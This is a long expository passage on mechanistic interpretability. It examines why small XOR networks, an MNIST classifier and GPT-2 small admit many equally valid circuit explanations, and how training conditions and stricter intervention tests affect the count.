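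No polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a sufficient circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one, or within any chosen percentage of its size. Adolfi and colleagues also rule out three kinds of probabilistic algorithm, including ones that give the right answer with high probability.

These worst-case results show that no efficient algorithm works on every network, but a particular trained network may still be easy to search. Adolfi and colleagues acknowledge that real networks may have internal structure, such as redundancy, that makes the search easier, though they think the evidence so far points the other way. The problems about a given input are NP-complete, so a program can translate them into questions about whether a logical formula can be true, and existing solvers often handle very large formulas of that kind. XOR has only four inputs to encode, so these solvers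 might extend the counts beyond k = 5 without examining each circuit separately, though listing every circuit would still be impractical if there were astronomically many.

The last row of the table describes the kind of circuit an efficient search can find, which Adolfi and colleagues call quasi-minimal. One way to find one is to remove neurons in a fixed order until the output changes, then put the last neuron back. This takes at most one run per neuron and produces a working circuit with a neuron whose removal breaks it. The other neurons in the circuit may be superfluous, and a different order may lead to a different circuit. Adolfi and colleagues argue that ACDC, which also removes one component at a time, is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits but unlikely to find minimal ones in general. They think this helps explain why its results vary so much between tasks and settings.

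Exhaustive search remains possible inside a small part of a large network. One such search tests whether the output on an input stays the same when any group of neurons in a set H, up to a chosen size, is removed. Adolfi and colleagues prove that this is manageable as long as H is small, because the number of groups depends on H and not on the rest of the network. Twenty neurons have about a million subsets, so a researcher could check every combination of twenty suspected backup neurons in a network far too large to search as a whole. The result would not cover circuits that run through neurons outside H.

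## How training conditions change the number of explanations

When a network learns one simple gate and training stops as soon as its answers are roughly right, many different sets of weights can work. Stricter or more varied training might therefore leave only one explanation. Méloux and colleagues examined this by varying the target gate, the number of gates learned at once, the point at which training stopped, the noise in the inputs and the balance of the training data. They report on their conference poster that the problem of multiple explanations persists with longer training, with noise and with several tasks. The counts did change, though, and noise increased one while decreasing another.

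### Longer training and skewed data

The loss measures how far a network's outputs are from the correct answers, and training continues until the loss falls below a chosen cut-off. Méloux and colleagues tried cut-offs from 0.1 down to 0.000001. The loss can fall this far without affecting either search.

Suppose the loss is cross-entropy, a common choice for outputs between 0 and 1. It is the average of −ln p over the inputs, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct answer. If the network's rounded answer for an input is wrong, p is at most 1/2, so that input contributes at least ln 2, or about 0.69, to the sum and at least 0.17 to the average over four inputs. A network with a loss below 0.1 therefore gets all four right.

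From that point on, the network can reduce its loss just by becoming more confident. Let g₁, g₂ and so on be the activations of the second hidden layer, v₁, v₂ and so on the weights of the output neuron, and c its bias. With the ordinary sigmoid σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), multiplying the output neuron's weights and bias by a constant λ > 1 changes the output from

$$\sigma\Big(\sum_j v_j g_j+c\Big)\quad\text{to}\quad\sigma\Big(\lambda\Big[\sum_j v_j g_j+c\Big]\Big)$$

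The sum keeps its sign in the full network, in every circuit and after every interchange intervention, so every rounded answer stays the same. The hidden activations don't change either, so both searches would return the same lists. If the sum is equally far from zero on all four inputs, λ = 6.1 is enough to reduce the loss from 0.1 to one millionth.

Gradient descent adjusts every layer at once, so the number of explanations in real networks can still change during long training. But low loss alone is not a reason to expect fewer explanations, because both searches round the output, which discards the extra confidence.

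Skewed data, in which some inputs appear more often than others, can affect which circuits are perfect only by changing the weights that training produces. Once the weights are fixed, the skew makes no difference, because a perfect circuit makes no mistakes on any input, however common or rare.

A severe skew in the training data may, however, change what the network learns. A wrong answer on an input that makes up a fraction q of the data adds at least 0.69q to the loss. If training stops once the loss falls below 0.1, the network can still be wrong on an input that makes up less than about 14% of the data. If (1,1) is that rare, the network might learn OR instead of XOR. Because circuit error is measured against the network's own answers, the search would then count explanations of OR, a simpler function.

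### Why noise reduces circuits and multiplies interpretations

Input noise had a clearer effect. As Méloux and colleagues increased it, the average number of perfect circuits fell by almost half, while the total number of interpretations more than doubled. The last row of the table below divides the number of interpretations by the number of circuits.

| | Less noise | More noise | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
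| Perfect circuits | 52.3 | 28.6 | −45% |
| Interpretations in all | 107,000 | 285,000 | × 2.7 |
| Interpretations per circuit | about 2,050 | about 9,970 | × 4.9 |

Noise should reduce the number of circuits. Removing connections usually brings some of the network's answers closer to the threshold between 0 and 1, so a circuit may answer correctly on the four clean inputs but fail when an input of 1 is changed to 0.9. Circuits that keep most of the network are less likely to fail this way, because their sums stay closer to those of the full network, which was trained to handle noise.

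If the surviving circuits are larger, each probably has more interpretations, because the choices at successive neurons multiply. Suppose every hidden neuron has two acceptable readings. A network with eight perfect circuits of four hidden neurons and two of six would have 8 × 2⁴ + 2 × 2⁶ = 256 interpretations. Another network, trained with noise, might have only five perfect circuits, but if all five had six hidden neurons, it would have 5 × 2⁶ = 320 interpretations.

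Noise may also change the number of readings per neuron. It spreads out the activations for each combination of incoming values, which can eliminate a threshold. But a network trained on noisy inputs may learn to keep its activation levels further apart, which would preserve thresholds or create new ones. The effect on each neuron need not be large. In a circuit with six hidden neurons, 30% more readings per neuron multiplies the number of interpretations by 1.3⁶, or about 4.8, which is nearly the whole increase per circuit.

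We can't tell from the totals alone which of these mechanisms was at work. But the algorithm-first counts barely changed, which suggests that the additional 178,000 interpretations include few new algorithms. Algorithm-first search tests its mappings by intervention, whereas circuit-first search keeps every gate that fits the reachable states. Small amounts of noise made the circuits more reliable but didn't help choose between gates, because the new inputs were near the same four corners and didn't produce the missing combinations of neuron values.

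### Learning several gates at once

Requiring a network to learn several gates might leave fewer neurons free to duplicate one another. Méloux and colleagues trained networks with three neurons in each hidden layer on one to six gates at once. The number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose to four and did not change significantly after that, but it stayed above one.

Fewer explanations passed as the number of gates grew, even though larger networks contain more candidate circuits. If each gate has its own output neuron, a network with n gates has 15 + 3n connections, which is 18 for one gate and 33 for six.

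One possible reason for the levelling off is that the gates overlap. If the six gates are the ones tabulated at the start, three of them follow directly from AND and OR:

$$\text{NAND}=1-\text{AND},\qquad \text{NOR}=1-\text{OR},\qquad \text{XOR}=\text{OR}-\text{AND}$$

Once the last hidden layer carries AND and OR, an output neuron can compute each of these three gates from a weighted sum of those two signals. Only implication needs another signal, because it gives 1 on (0,1) and 0 on (1,0), while each of the other five gates gives the same answer on both inputs.

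A set of gates is independent if none of them equals a weighted sum of the others plus a constant. An independent set can include at most three of the six gates, such as AND, OR and implication. If researchers pick the gates at random, the average number of independent gates is as follows.

| Gates learned | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent gates, on average | 1.00 | 1.87 | 2.40 | 2.67 | 2.83 | 3.00 |

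Five-sixths of the increase has happened by the fourth gate, and the number of explanations also stopped falling at four gates. The match may be a coincidence, and the number could have kept falling by too little to detect. An experiment could test the connection by adding a second gate to a network that already computes AND. If the connection is real, adding NAND should have little effect on the number of explanations, and adding implication should have a larger one.

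Independent gates could reduce the number of explanations by using up spare neurons. In the network that contains circuit 8, two first-layer neurons carry the OR signal, and the search lists a separate mapping for each. A last hidden layer of three neurons that must carry three independent signals has little room for such copies. Some ambiguity would still remain, because Alice's and Bob's variables can both come from a layer of three neurons that all affect the output.

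### Sparsity and simpler tasks

Penalising spare neurons during training is a more direct way to remove them. L1 regularisation adds a penalty to the loss equal to a constant times the sum of the absolute values of the weights. This pushes weights towards zero unless they reduce the rest of the loss enough to offset the penalty. Orthogonalisation usually means pushing the weight vectors of different neurons towards right angles, so that the neurons respond to different features.

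*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* tested both methods in small MLPs trained on Boolean tasks. Both correlated only weakly with uniqueness, whereas wider networks clearly had more equivalent circuits. The study's abstract gives no figures for either effect, so the methods' benefit could be small or almost zero.

*Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) trained an MLP with three hidden layers of 300 neurons on five related rules for binary sequences at the same time, with an L1-type penalty. Weights that served only one rule or a few were more common in the deeper layers, and this pattern recurred in independently trained networks. Groups of weights selected for a set of rules still worked for those rules, but less well for others. Sparse training can therefore separate the weights used for different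 tasks. The experiment did not measure how many circuits could perform each task, so its results are compatible with sparsity having only a weak effect on whether a circuit is unique.

The way circuits are counted may hide the benefit of sparsity. Pushing weights to zero removes real alternatives but also adds duplicates to the count, because a perfect circuit stays perfect whether it includes or omits a connection with zero weight.

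In an extreme case, a (2, 3, 3, 1) network computes XOR with seven connections, and the other eleven have a weight of zero. Two first-layer neurons compute OR and NAND from both inputs, one second-layer neuron computes their AND, and the output neuron copies it. Removing any of the seven connections breaks the circuit, so the network has only one mechanism.

Now count the circuits that contain all seven connections, with every neuron on a path from input to output. The OR neuron must feed the AND neuron and may also feed either, both or neither of the other two second-layer neurons, which gives it 4 options. The NAND neuron has the same 4. The idle first-layer neuron has all 22 options open to a first-layer neuron when k = 3. These choices determine the rest of the circuit, so the network has

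$$4\times4\times22=352$$

perfect circuits. The main example of Méloux and colleagues had only 85. A search that first deleted connections with zero weight would find just one. In practice, training usually leaves small weights instead of exact zeros, but if they are too small to change a rounded answer, the effect on the count is the same. A fair test of L1 regularisation would therefore have to merge the duplicates before counting.

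Orthogonalisation has a separate limit in the first layer. Each neuron there has two incoming weights, one for each input, and at most two nonzero vectors in a plane can be at right angles to each other. With three first-layer neurons, at least two of the weight vectors must overlap unless one neuron's weights are both zero.

*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* found task complexity to be a strong predictor of non-uniqueness. Simpler tasks left networks with one pathway but more redundant circuits, which the same arithmetic helps to explain. AND leaves more of the network idle than XOR does, and each idle part adds circuits without adding a pathway. AND needs only four working connections: both inputs feed one first-layer neuron, which feeds one second-layer neuron, which feeds the output. If all other weights are zero, the working first-layer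 neuron has 4 options and each of the two idle ones has 22, which makes 4 × 22 × 22 circuits, or nearly 2,000, compared with 352 for XOR.

A simpler task may therefore make an explanation more unique if we count pathways, but less unique if we count circuits.

Some gates are equally complex, such as AND and NAND. Reversing the signs of the output neuron's weights and bias turns a network for AND into one for NAND. This also reverses every circuit's rounded outputs, so the same circuits are perfect in both networks. If positive and negative starting weights are equally likely, and the loss treats 0 and 1 alike, every training run on AND has an equally likely counterpart on NAND with identical hidden neurons. The two gates must therefore have the same average number of perfect circuits, and so must OR and NOR. In a comparison of the six gates, a gap between AND and NAND would be sampling error,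 and its size would help in judging whether a gap between AND and XOR is meaningful.

Networks with more to compute had fewer surplus explanations in both the complexity result and the multi-gate result, but the two results concern different changes and different counts. Replacing AND with XOR makes the task more complex without adding a gate, whereas going from AND alone to AND and NAND together doubles the number of gates but adds little complexity. The complexity result also distinguishes pathways from redundant circuits, which the multi-gate totals don't. A harder task could leave a network with fewer redundant circuits but more separate pathways, and a fall in the total number of explanations would then hide an increase in competing accounts of the mechanism.

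### Networks that never trained

Random weights occasionally produce a network that computes a logic gate without training. Méloux and colleagues found that these networks also have several explanations. Gradient descent therefore can't be the only source of multiple explanations, although this result doesn't show how much training increases or reduces their number.

It is less clear whether the result also discredits the explanations of trained networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites the result along with other cases in which methods produced plausible explanations of random networks. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis that did not correct for the number of comparisons found regions of its brain that appeared to respond to the emotions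 in the pictures.

The paper reserves "dead salmon" for an analysis that returns an explanation for a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. Analyzing a random network that computes XOR doesn't meet that definition, because the network does contain a mechanism for XOR and some of the explanations may be correct. The untrained language models that Sutter and colleagues studied are a better match, because complex mappings fitted them perfectly even though they couldn't perform the task.

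To guard against false discoveries of this kind, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes applying the same method to the trained network and to a set of randomised ones. Let T measure how well an explanation fits, with T_obs for the trained network and T_b for each of B randomised networks. The p-value is

$$\hat p=\frac{1+\#\{b:\,T_b\ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}$$

The count in the numerator is the number of randomised networks whose explanations fit at least as well. With 100 randomised networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.0099.

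The paper applies this test to probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property from a network's activations. One set of probes used the activations of BERT, an early language model, to predict whether film reviews were positive or negative. Probes on every layer clearly beat random guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 copies of the model with random weights.

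A layer can contain information even if it doesn't outperform a random network. In a second experiment, probes identified parts of speech, and only BERT's middle layers significantly outperformed the randomised copies. The paper warns against concluding that the other layers lack this information, because much of it is already present in the representations of individual words and survives a pass through random layers. A comparison with guessing would count that information too, while the comparison with randomised copies measures what the trained layers add.

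For exhaustive circuit search, the test can never give a positive result if T is the obvious choice, the accuracy of the best circuit. Every network scores perfectly, because the full network counts as a circuit and always reproduces its own answers. All B random networks then tie with the trained one, and the p-value is (1 + B)/(B + 1) = 1. The p-value is also 1 with IIA if the trained network and all the random ones each have at least one perfect mapping.

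A more useful measure would be the number of explanations, or the size of the smallest perfect circuit. If a trained XOR network had fewer explanations than each of 100 random networks that compute XOR, the p-value would be 0.0099. That would be good evidence that training reduces the number of explanations, but it would not show which explanation is right. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes a similar point about randomised comparisons in general, calling the removal of false positives "a low bar" because several incompatible explanations can still fit the trained network equally well.

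The choice of random networks also determines what the comparison measures. Most sets of random weights don't compute XOR, so a comparison with all random networks would largely measure whether the network learned the task. Keeping only those that do compute XOR holds the behaviour fixed and isolates the effect of training. The paper lists other options, such as randomising a single block of the network or using a partly trained copy, and advises researchers to report their choice because each comparison measures something different.

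A hand-built network would be a better check for false explanations than a random one. For example, if a search returned Alice's algorithm for a network whose only hidden layer computes just OR and NAND, the result would definitely be wrong. Researchers could build many larger networks around known algorithms and measure how often a search returns an algorithm that isn't there. They can't measure this with random networks, because nobody knows in advance which algorithms those contain.

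## Whether stricter tests can pick one circuit from a complete list

Changes in training altered the number of explanations but did not reliably reduce it to one. The alternative is to keep the network as it is and apply stricter tests. Méloux and colleagues discuss four responses to the ties they found. Researchers could prefer the sparsest circuit, require the algorithm to match the network more fully under intervention, or require an explanation to pass several kinds of test. They could also accept several explanations, provided that each one lets them predict and control the network's behaviour. In 2026, a series of experiments on a small XOR network tried versions of the first three responses, with partial success.

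### Choosing the sparsest circuit

With a complete list, a researcher can look up the smallest perfect circuit, but there may be more than one. Méloux and colleagues reported that sparsity was not enough to pick one circuit in their networks. In the 2026 experiments, two perfect circuits had the same number of connections and differed only in which connections they kept.

The winner also depends on what the rule counts. In a network with two hidden layers, XOR needs at least three hidden neurons. The seven-connection circuit described earlier has two in the first layer, for OR and NAND, and one in the second. Another circuit has one first-layer neuron that adds up the inputs and feeds two second-layer neurons, one of which responds when at least one input is on and the other only when both are. This circuit has 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 connections. If a network contained both circuits, counting neurons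 would leave a tie, and counting connections would select the six-connection circuit. But circuit-first search can interpret only the seven-connection circuit, because the first-layer neuron in the six-connection one can't be usefully read as 0 or 1.

Without a complete list of circuits, researchers usually prune a network one component at a time, which can miss the smallest circuit. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives an example in which two components cancel each other. As a simple case, suppose an output neuron computes whether x − 1/2 + 3a − 3b is positive, where a and b are neurons that always equal 1. Removing a makes the output 0 on every input, and removing b makes it 1 on every input, so pruning keeps both, even though removing them together would leave the output unchanged.

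Pruning also involves choosing between components that seem equally dispensable. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) includes a checklist for claims to have found a minimal circuit. The paper's auditing tool applied it to an explanation of a toy circuit for the name-completion task. The explanation met most of the criteria but failed the checks for multiple initialisations and for exploring ties during pruning. According to the paper, either failure can mean that the circuit is unstable or one of several equally plausible solutions.

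### Restricting the candidates or enriching the tests

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a later paper from the same group as the XOR enumerations, separates two causes of ties. In underspecification, the permitted explanations are so flexible that many fit the same data, and the remedy is to restrict them, for example by limiting their size. In overdetermination, the network contains several pathways that can each produce the behaviour on their own. The remedy is to test the network further, usually with more targeted interventions.

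Requiring sparsity restricts which circuits qualify, so it works well for ruling out a circuit that carries a dead connection. When a pathway is duplicated, as in the two-pathway example, sparsity favours a circuit with one copy, whereas richer interventions favour the circuit with both.

Requiring a fuller causal match is a remedy of the second kind, and it can rule out some mappings. The published mappings for the appendix network passed when one variable changed at a time, but some would fail if both changed together. However, a perfect IIA for one explanation is not evidence against its rivals, and nearly every algorithm passes if the mappings are flexible enough.

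Adding a pass-or-fail test can remove circuits from the list, possibly all of them, but can't add any. If the criteria instead rank circuits, the rankings can conflict, and someone then has to decide how much weight to give each one.

### Whether an explanation needs to be unique

On a pragmatic view, uniqueness may not matter. People want explanations to predict what a network will do or to change it, and two explanations that serve those purposes equally well are both good. Alice and Bob described one XOR network with different algorithms, yet both correctly predicted its output for all eight ways of setting its hidden neurons to 0 or 1. For someone who cares only about those settings, either algorithm works equally well. A researcher looking for hypotheses to test can also start from any of the tied explanations.

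*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shares this view of the purpose of explanation, and holds that no single type of description is correct for every use. But it argues that pragmatism applies only to the choice of question. A researcher chooses three things: a distribution μ over the queries that the explanation must answer, a set 𝓔 of permitted explanations, and a measure D of how wrong an answer is. Write q(N) for the network's true answer to query q and S_e(q) for the answer that explanation e gives. The expected error of e is

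$$L_\mu(e)=\mathbb{E}_{q\sim\mu}\big[D\big(q(N),S_e(q)\big)\big]$$

Once μ, 𝓔 and D are fixed, the network determines which explanation has the lowest error. If several tie, the paper recommends reporting all of them instead of choosing one arbitrarily. Circuit error and IIA both fit this scheme. Circuit error uses ordinary inputs as queries, and IIA uses interchange interventions and equals 1 − L.

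One argument for insisting on uniqueness comes from realism, the view that a network implements one particular algorithm and that interpretability should find it. The paper does not reject realism, but points out that a realist needs evidence that singles out the true algorithm, so identifiability matters even more under realism.

The choice between explanations also matters in practice, because explanations that agree on every query tested so far can disagree on the next one. An engineer who disables the only pathway in a circuit may find that the behaviour continues through a pathway the circuit left out. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) accepts the finding that explanations need not be unique and measures the consequences for explanations filed with a regulator. The study varied seven choices in the analysis and traced their effect on the resulting regulatory statement. The circuits it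 obtained were not functionally interchangeable. For those circuits, the pragmatic defence fails by its own standard, because it assumes that competing explanations do the same job.

Most uses therefore seem to require only that the tied explanations agree about whatever the user plans to do, not that there be a single explanation. Checking this agreement requires more than one explanation to compare. Someone who plans to intervene on a network should include those interventions in μ before accepting a tie as harmless.

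### The "Which Circuit is it?" experiments

"Which Circuit is it?", a 2026 series of posts on the discussion forum LessWrong, starts from the results of Méloux and colleagues and examines how to choose among the competing circuits. It lists every circuit in a small network trained on XOR, then applies increasingly strict tests: first comparing outputs, then changing activations, and finally swapping activations between two runs.

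The series describes each circuit with a node mask, which records the neurons the circuit keeps, and an edge mask, which records the connections it keeps between those neurons. One node mask can have many edge masks, which the series calls edge variants. Several node masks gave perfect accuracy on the four inputs. Many of these did not contain one another, and each had a few edge variants that also gave perfect accuracy.

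The network uses the tanh activation function, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. The series describes two hidden layers of two neurons each, but this conflicts with its mask numbers. A network of that size has only 2⁴ = 16 node masks, whereas the series discusses masks numbered 34, 44 and 47. Two layers of three neurons have 64 node masks, or 49 if each layer must keep at least one neuron. The series elsewhere mentions a "3-wide, 2-deep" network, so each layer most likely has three neurons.

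To simplify the comparison, the series first tests only the fullest edge variant of each node mask, and examines the sparser variants once a mask has won. In a network with three neurons per layer, this means testing at most 49 of the 10,647 circuits counted earlier. This shortcut could miss a sparser variant of a losing mask that would have beaten the winner.

### Comparing outputs

Masks 34 and 44, the two best candidates, both gave the right bit on all four inputs. The series then compared their logits, the numbers that the output neuron computes before rounding. Here, a positive logit means 1 and a negative one means 0.

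Adding noise to the inputs made every circuit sometimes disagree with the full network, but it barely separated masks 34 and 44. On (0,0), the logits of mask 44 seemed to follow the network's more closely, but mask 34 agreed with the network's bits more often. The series also tested inputs far outside the training range, such as (0,10) in place of (0,1), for which the ideal answer is still 1, but these did not settle the choice either.

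The circuits differed more sharply in a second network, trained almost without noise, but the best one was no clearer. Of the two leading masks, mask 44 was more robust to noise and mask 47 did better on inputs outside the training range. This may be because training without noise fixes a network's answers only near the four corners. Elsewhere the network and its circuits can behave in almost any way, and both leading circuits extrapolated unreliably in the series' tests.

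Some circuits in these tests outperformed the full network under noise, which counts against them as explanations. A circuit that explains a network should make the same mistakes as the network, so a circuit that answers XOR correctly where the network fails is less faithful. Tests of this kind need to score agreement with the network separately from agreement with the XOR gate.

Another weakness of random noise is that a circuit can pass on every sample and still fail between them. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* replaces samples with proofs that a circuit stays faithful throughout a region around an input. In vision models, the paper found that circuits that had passed sampling-based tests became unfaithful under even infinitesimal perturbations. For the XOR network, such proofs could establish how far from each corner a circuit agrees with the network. Exact ties in that distance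 would be rarer than ties in four bits, but comparing outputs could not separate two circuits that computed exactly the same function.

### Changing activations

The next tests change the value of one or more neurons and compare the effects on the circuit and the full network. Changing neurons in the circuit should change both outputs in the same way, while changing neurons outside it should hardly affect the network's output, since the circuit is supposed to contain everything that matters. The series used both ordinary and extreme activation values in each test.

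| Neuron changed | Ordinary values | Extreme values |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the circuit | Mask 34 follows the network slightly better than mask 44 | Most circuits pass |
| Outside the circuit | Both masks pass | Every circuit fails |

Mask 34 had the better average across the four conditions. The average adds little, however, because only the top left cell clearly separates the two masks, and the series describes the gap as too small to be convincing.

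The two extreme conditions were unlikely to help. Inside the circuit, the series suggests, extreme values push tanh to the flat ends of its range, where all circuits behave alike. Outside the circuit, suppose the test changes the activation of an excluded second-layer neuron from its normal value a₀ to a. If the neuron's weight to the output is v, the network's logit shifts by v(a − a₀). Unless v is zero, a large enough a of the right sign will reverse the network's answer, however faithful the circuit is in normal operation. A tanh neuron can't produce an activation above 1, so failing this test is weak evidence about how the network works on real inputs.

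The series concludes more broadly from the failures that the boundary between a circuit and the rest of the network "leaks". That is a reasonable warning about faults and unusual conditions. For ranking circuits, it would be more useful to report how much the activation of a neuron outside the circuit has to change before the network's answer changes, and to compare that amount with the neuron's normal range.

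### Swapping activations between two runs

The strongest tests are in the fourth post, *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*. It runs the network on a clean input and on a different, corrupted input, then copies activations from one run into the other. Copying clean values into the corrupted run is called denoising, and the reverse is called noising. The post treats the whole circuit as one component and the rest of the network as its environment. Applying each operation to the circuit and to its environment gives four scores.

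| Score | Run on | Activations replaced | The circuit passes if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | corrupted input | the circuit's, with clean values | the clean output returns |
| Necessity | clean input | the circuit's, with corrupted values | the clean output disappears |
| Completeness | corrupted input | the environment's, with clean values | the clean output does not return |
| Independence | clean input | the environment's, with corrupted values | the clean output remains |

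Several circuits had perfect scores for sufficiency and necessity. On both completeness and independence, mask 34 alone scored highest.

The last two scores seem to repeat the first two, so it isn't obvious why they should be more selective. Sufficiency and independence both combine a clean circuit with a corrupted environment and test whether the network produces the clean output. Necessity and completeness both combine a corrupted circuit with a clean environment. The scores in each pair would be identical if every neuron stayed fixed at its value from one run or the other. They evidently differ because neurons that the test doesn't replace can change in response to the ones it replaces.

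A three-neuron example shows the effect. Neuron P copies an input X, neurons R and S both copy P, and the network outputs 1 if R or S is 1. The circuit {P, R} perfectly reproduces the network's output when run alone. Its environment, the rest of the network, is S.

| Score | Clean X = 1, corrupted X = 0 | Clean X = 0, corrupted X = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | pass | pass |
| Necessity | pass | pass |
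| Completeness | **fail** | pass |
| Independence | pass | **fail** |

In the sufficiency test, replacing P also changes S, because S copies P, so the circuit's score includes the effect of S. In the completeness test, S is set directly to 1 while P and R stay at 0, and the output returns to 1 without any contribution from the circuit. The first two scores are therefore lenient towards any circuit that controls the early layers, while the last two reveal a second pathway.

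The stricter tests are selective, but they favour large circuits. The full network has nothing outside it to replace, so it passes all four tests whenever the clean and corrupted outputs differ. A circuit that leaves out only a nearly idle neuron will do almost as well. A ranking by completeness and independence must therefore exclude the full network and compare circuits of similar size. Otherwise, mask 34 may rank highly just because it leaves out the neurons that matter least.

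The scores are also coarse. The post calculates them on the four ideal inputs, and only pairs with different XOR outputs can show whether the clean output returns or disappears. There are eight such ordered pairs, so a score that counts passes can take at most nine values.

### Why the edge variants stay tied

After mask 34 won, the series compared its edge variants, which all had the same four scores. Some of these variants were not contained in one another, so the tie was not just between a circuit and a slightly larger copy. According to the series, this suggests that tests based on activations may have reached their limit.

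A simpler explanation is that the four tests don't take edges into account. Each test replaces the activations of a set of neurons in the full network and measures the full network's output. Two circuits with the same neurons but different edges therefore get the same replacements and the same scores, so they would tie in any network.

Tests on activations can also isolate single connections. If second-layer neuron j receives the sum of w_ij h_i over first-layer neurons i, a researcher can test only the connection from i to j by replacing h_i with its clean value in that one sum and leaving it unchanged everywhere else. Conmy and colleagues' search method works on single connections in language models. In the XOR network, such a test would show whether the tied variants differ in connections that affect the output. If they don't, the variants are duplicates and the tie is harmless.

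The next planned step in the series is to work with the network's parameters, meaning its weights and biases. Goodfire, an interpretability company, has developed a method for this called adVersarial Parameter Decomposition. It splits a network's parameters into simple subcomponents and requires the behaviour to survive when many of them are removed, even when the removals are chosen to destroy it. This is stricter than the test on neurons outside the circuit because it searches for the most damaging removal instead of relying on a few preset values. Several different decompositions could still pass, so the method would also need a count of them.

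### What a replication would need to measure

The series shows that stronger tests can separate circuits that weaker ones leave tied, but not how often they leave only one. The comparisons cover two trained XOR networks, and only one of them went through the later tests. These tests have little sampling error because a small network can be run on every relevant input, so the uncertainty is about whether the results hold for other networks.

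Suppose the tests leave a single circuit in a fraction p of all trained networks. Finding a single circuit left in one network is compatible with a p of only 5%. To show with 95% confidence that p is at least 95%, researchers would need to get this result in 59 networks in a row, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just below 0.05. This would take little compute. Even if they tested every edge variant, they would have fewer than 630,000 circuits to test across 59 networks with three neurons per layer.

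A replication would have to describe the winning circuits by features that don't depend on how the hidden neurons are numbered, such as the number of neurons in each layer and the function each neuron computes. Checking whether mask 34 wins again wouldn't be enough, because the numbering is arbitrary and mask 34 may refer to different neurons in each equivalent version of the network. Reordering the neurons in two layers of three gives 3! × 3! = 36 versions. With tanh, reversing the signs of a neuron's bias and of all the weights into and out of it also leaves the network's output unchanged, which brings the total to 36 × 2⁶ = 2,304.

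For each network, the useful results would be the number of circuits left after each test, the gap between the best and second-best scores, and the size of the circuits. Where ties remain, it matters how different the tied circuits are. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* measures this with the intersection over union (IoU) of their connections, which is the number of connections that both circuits contain, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. A seven-connection circuit and a copy with one dead connection added have an IoU of 7/8, while two circuits with no connections in common have an IoU of 0. A network with fifty tied circuits that nearly all overlap is much closer to having a unique explanation than a network with two tied circuits that share no connections.

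Researchers would also have to repeat the analysis with different ablations, noise levels and corrupted inputs, because if the selected circuit changes with these settings, the selection depends on the method as much as on the network. *Explanation Multiplicity* varied its seven choices for this reason.

Even a stable winner could be the wrong circuit. Only the gate is known in the series' networks, not which neurons and connections compute it, although the series describes them as having a known ground truth. The hand-built networks suggested earlier would show how often the tests select the planted circuit.

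## Evidence from networks too large to search completely

The complete lists come from networks with fewer than 15 neurons and tasks with four distinct inputs. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that language models are drastically different from these networks and that the ambiguity might disappear in them. But they argue that anyone who thinks it does has to show why, since researchers judge explanations of large models by similar criteria.

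Large networks could have either fewer or more competing circuits than small ones. A realistic task has thousands of distinct inputs, and each of them can rule out candidates. But a large network has far more candidates, and researchers often accept a language-model circuit that keeps most of the model's accuracy, whereas the XOR searches required zero error. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* adds that the two kinds of study define circuits differently, because circuits in language models usually connect whole blocks of neurons.

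Whichever effect is stronger, the evidence from large networks is one-sided. Without a complete list, it can refute uniqueness but not confirm it.

### Twenty-one connections in a digit classifier

Part of a large network may be small enough to search. Méloux and colleagues trained a network of shape (784, 128, 128, 3, 3, 3, 1) to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones in MNIST, a standard collection of digit images. They split it at the first layer of three neurons, ran the training images through the earlier part, and used the resulting activations as inputs to the later part, a (3, 3, 3, 1) network with 21 connections. Their search found 3,209 valid circuits in this smaller network.

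They argue that the whole network must have at least 3,209 valid circuits, provided that the earlier part contains a valid circuit, because any of the 3,209 can continue that circuit to the output. This condition always holds, because the complete earlier part counts as a circuit. It produces exactly the activations used in the search, so joining it to each of the 3,209 gives 3,209 valid circuits for the whole network.

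However, these circuits differ only in the last layers. They share all 117,120 connections before the split, so the search explored about 0.02% of the network's connections. It did not test whether the earlier layers could work in several ways.

A (3, 3, 3, 1) network has 124,999 circuits if every neuron must lie on a path from input to output, and the 3,209 circuits are 2.6% of that total. The share was below 1% in the two XOR networks. Zeros and ones are easy to tell apart, so the earlier layers may already have separated them, leaving little computation for the last layers. Many of the 3,209 circuits would then differ only in idle connections.

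A large network almost certainly has more than one perfect circuit because it has idle connections, so it is more informative to ask how different the circuits can be.

### Nearly separate circuits in GPT-2 small

In a language model, the connections usually run between attention heads, which move information from one word to another, and MLP blocks, which process each word separately. GPT-2 small has 32,491 of them. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* describes a search designed to find circuits that share as few connections as possible. Each connection e has an adjustable score l_e, and σ(l_e) represents how strongly the search favours keeping it. Once the search has found a circuit R, the next run adds a penalty for reusing R's connections:

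$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{overlap}}=\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e\in R}\sigma(l_e)$$

Here |E| is the total number of connections. The other terms of the loss reward circuits that are small, that perform the task when every other connection is set to zero, and without which the rest of the model cannot perform it.

On the name-completion task, this search found two circuits that both chose the correct name every time.

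| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Accuracy alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the rest of the model | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The circuits share 96 connections, for an intersection over union (IoU) of 4.1%. Two random sets of the same sizes would share about 46, so the overlap is about twice that expected by chance but still very small. Across nine benchmarks, which also cover grammar and code, the paired circuits had IoUs between 4.1% and 11.0%, and every circuit was more than 91% accurate.

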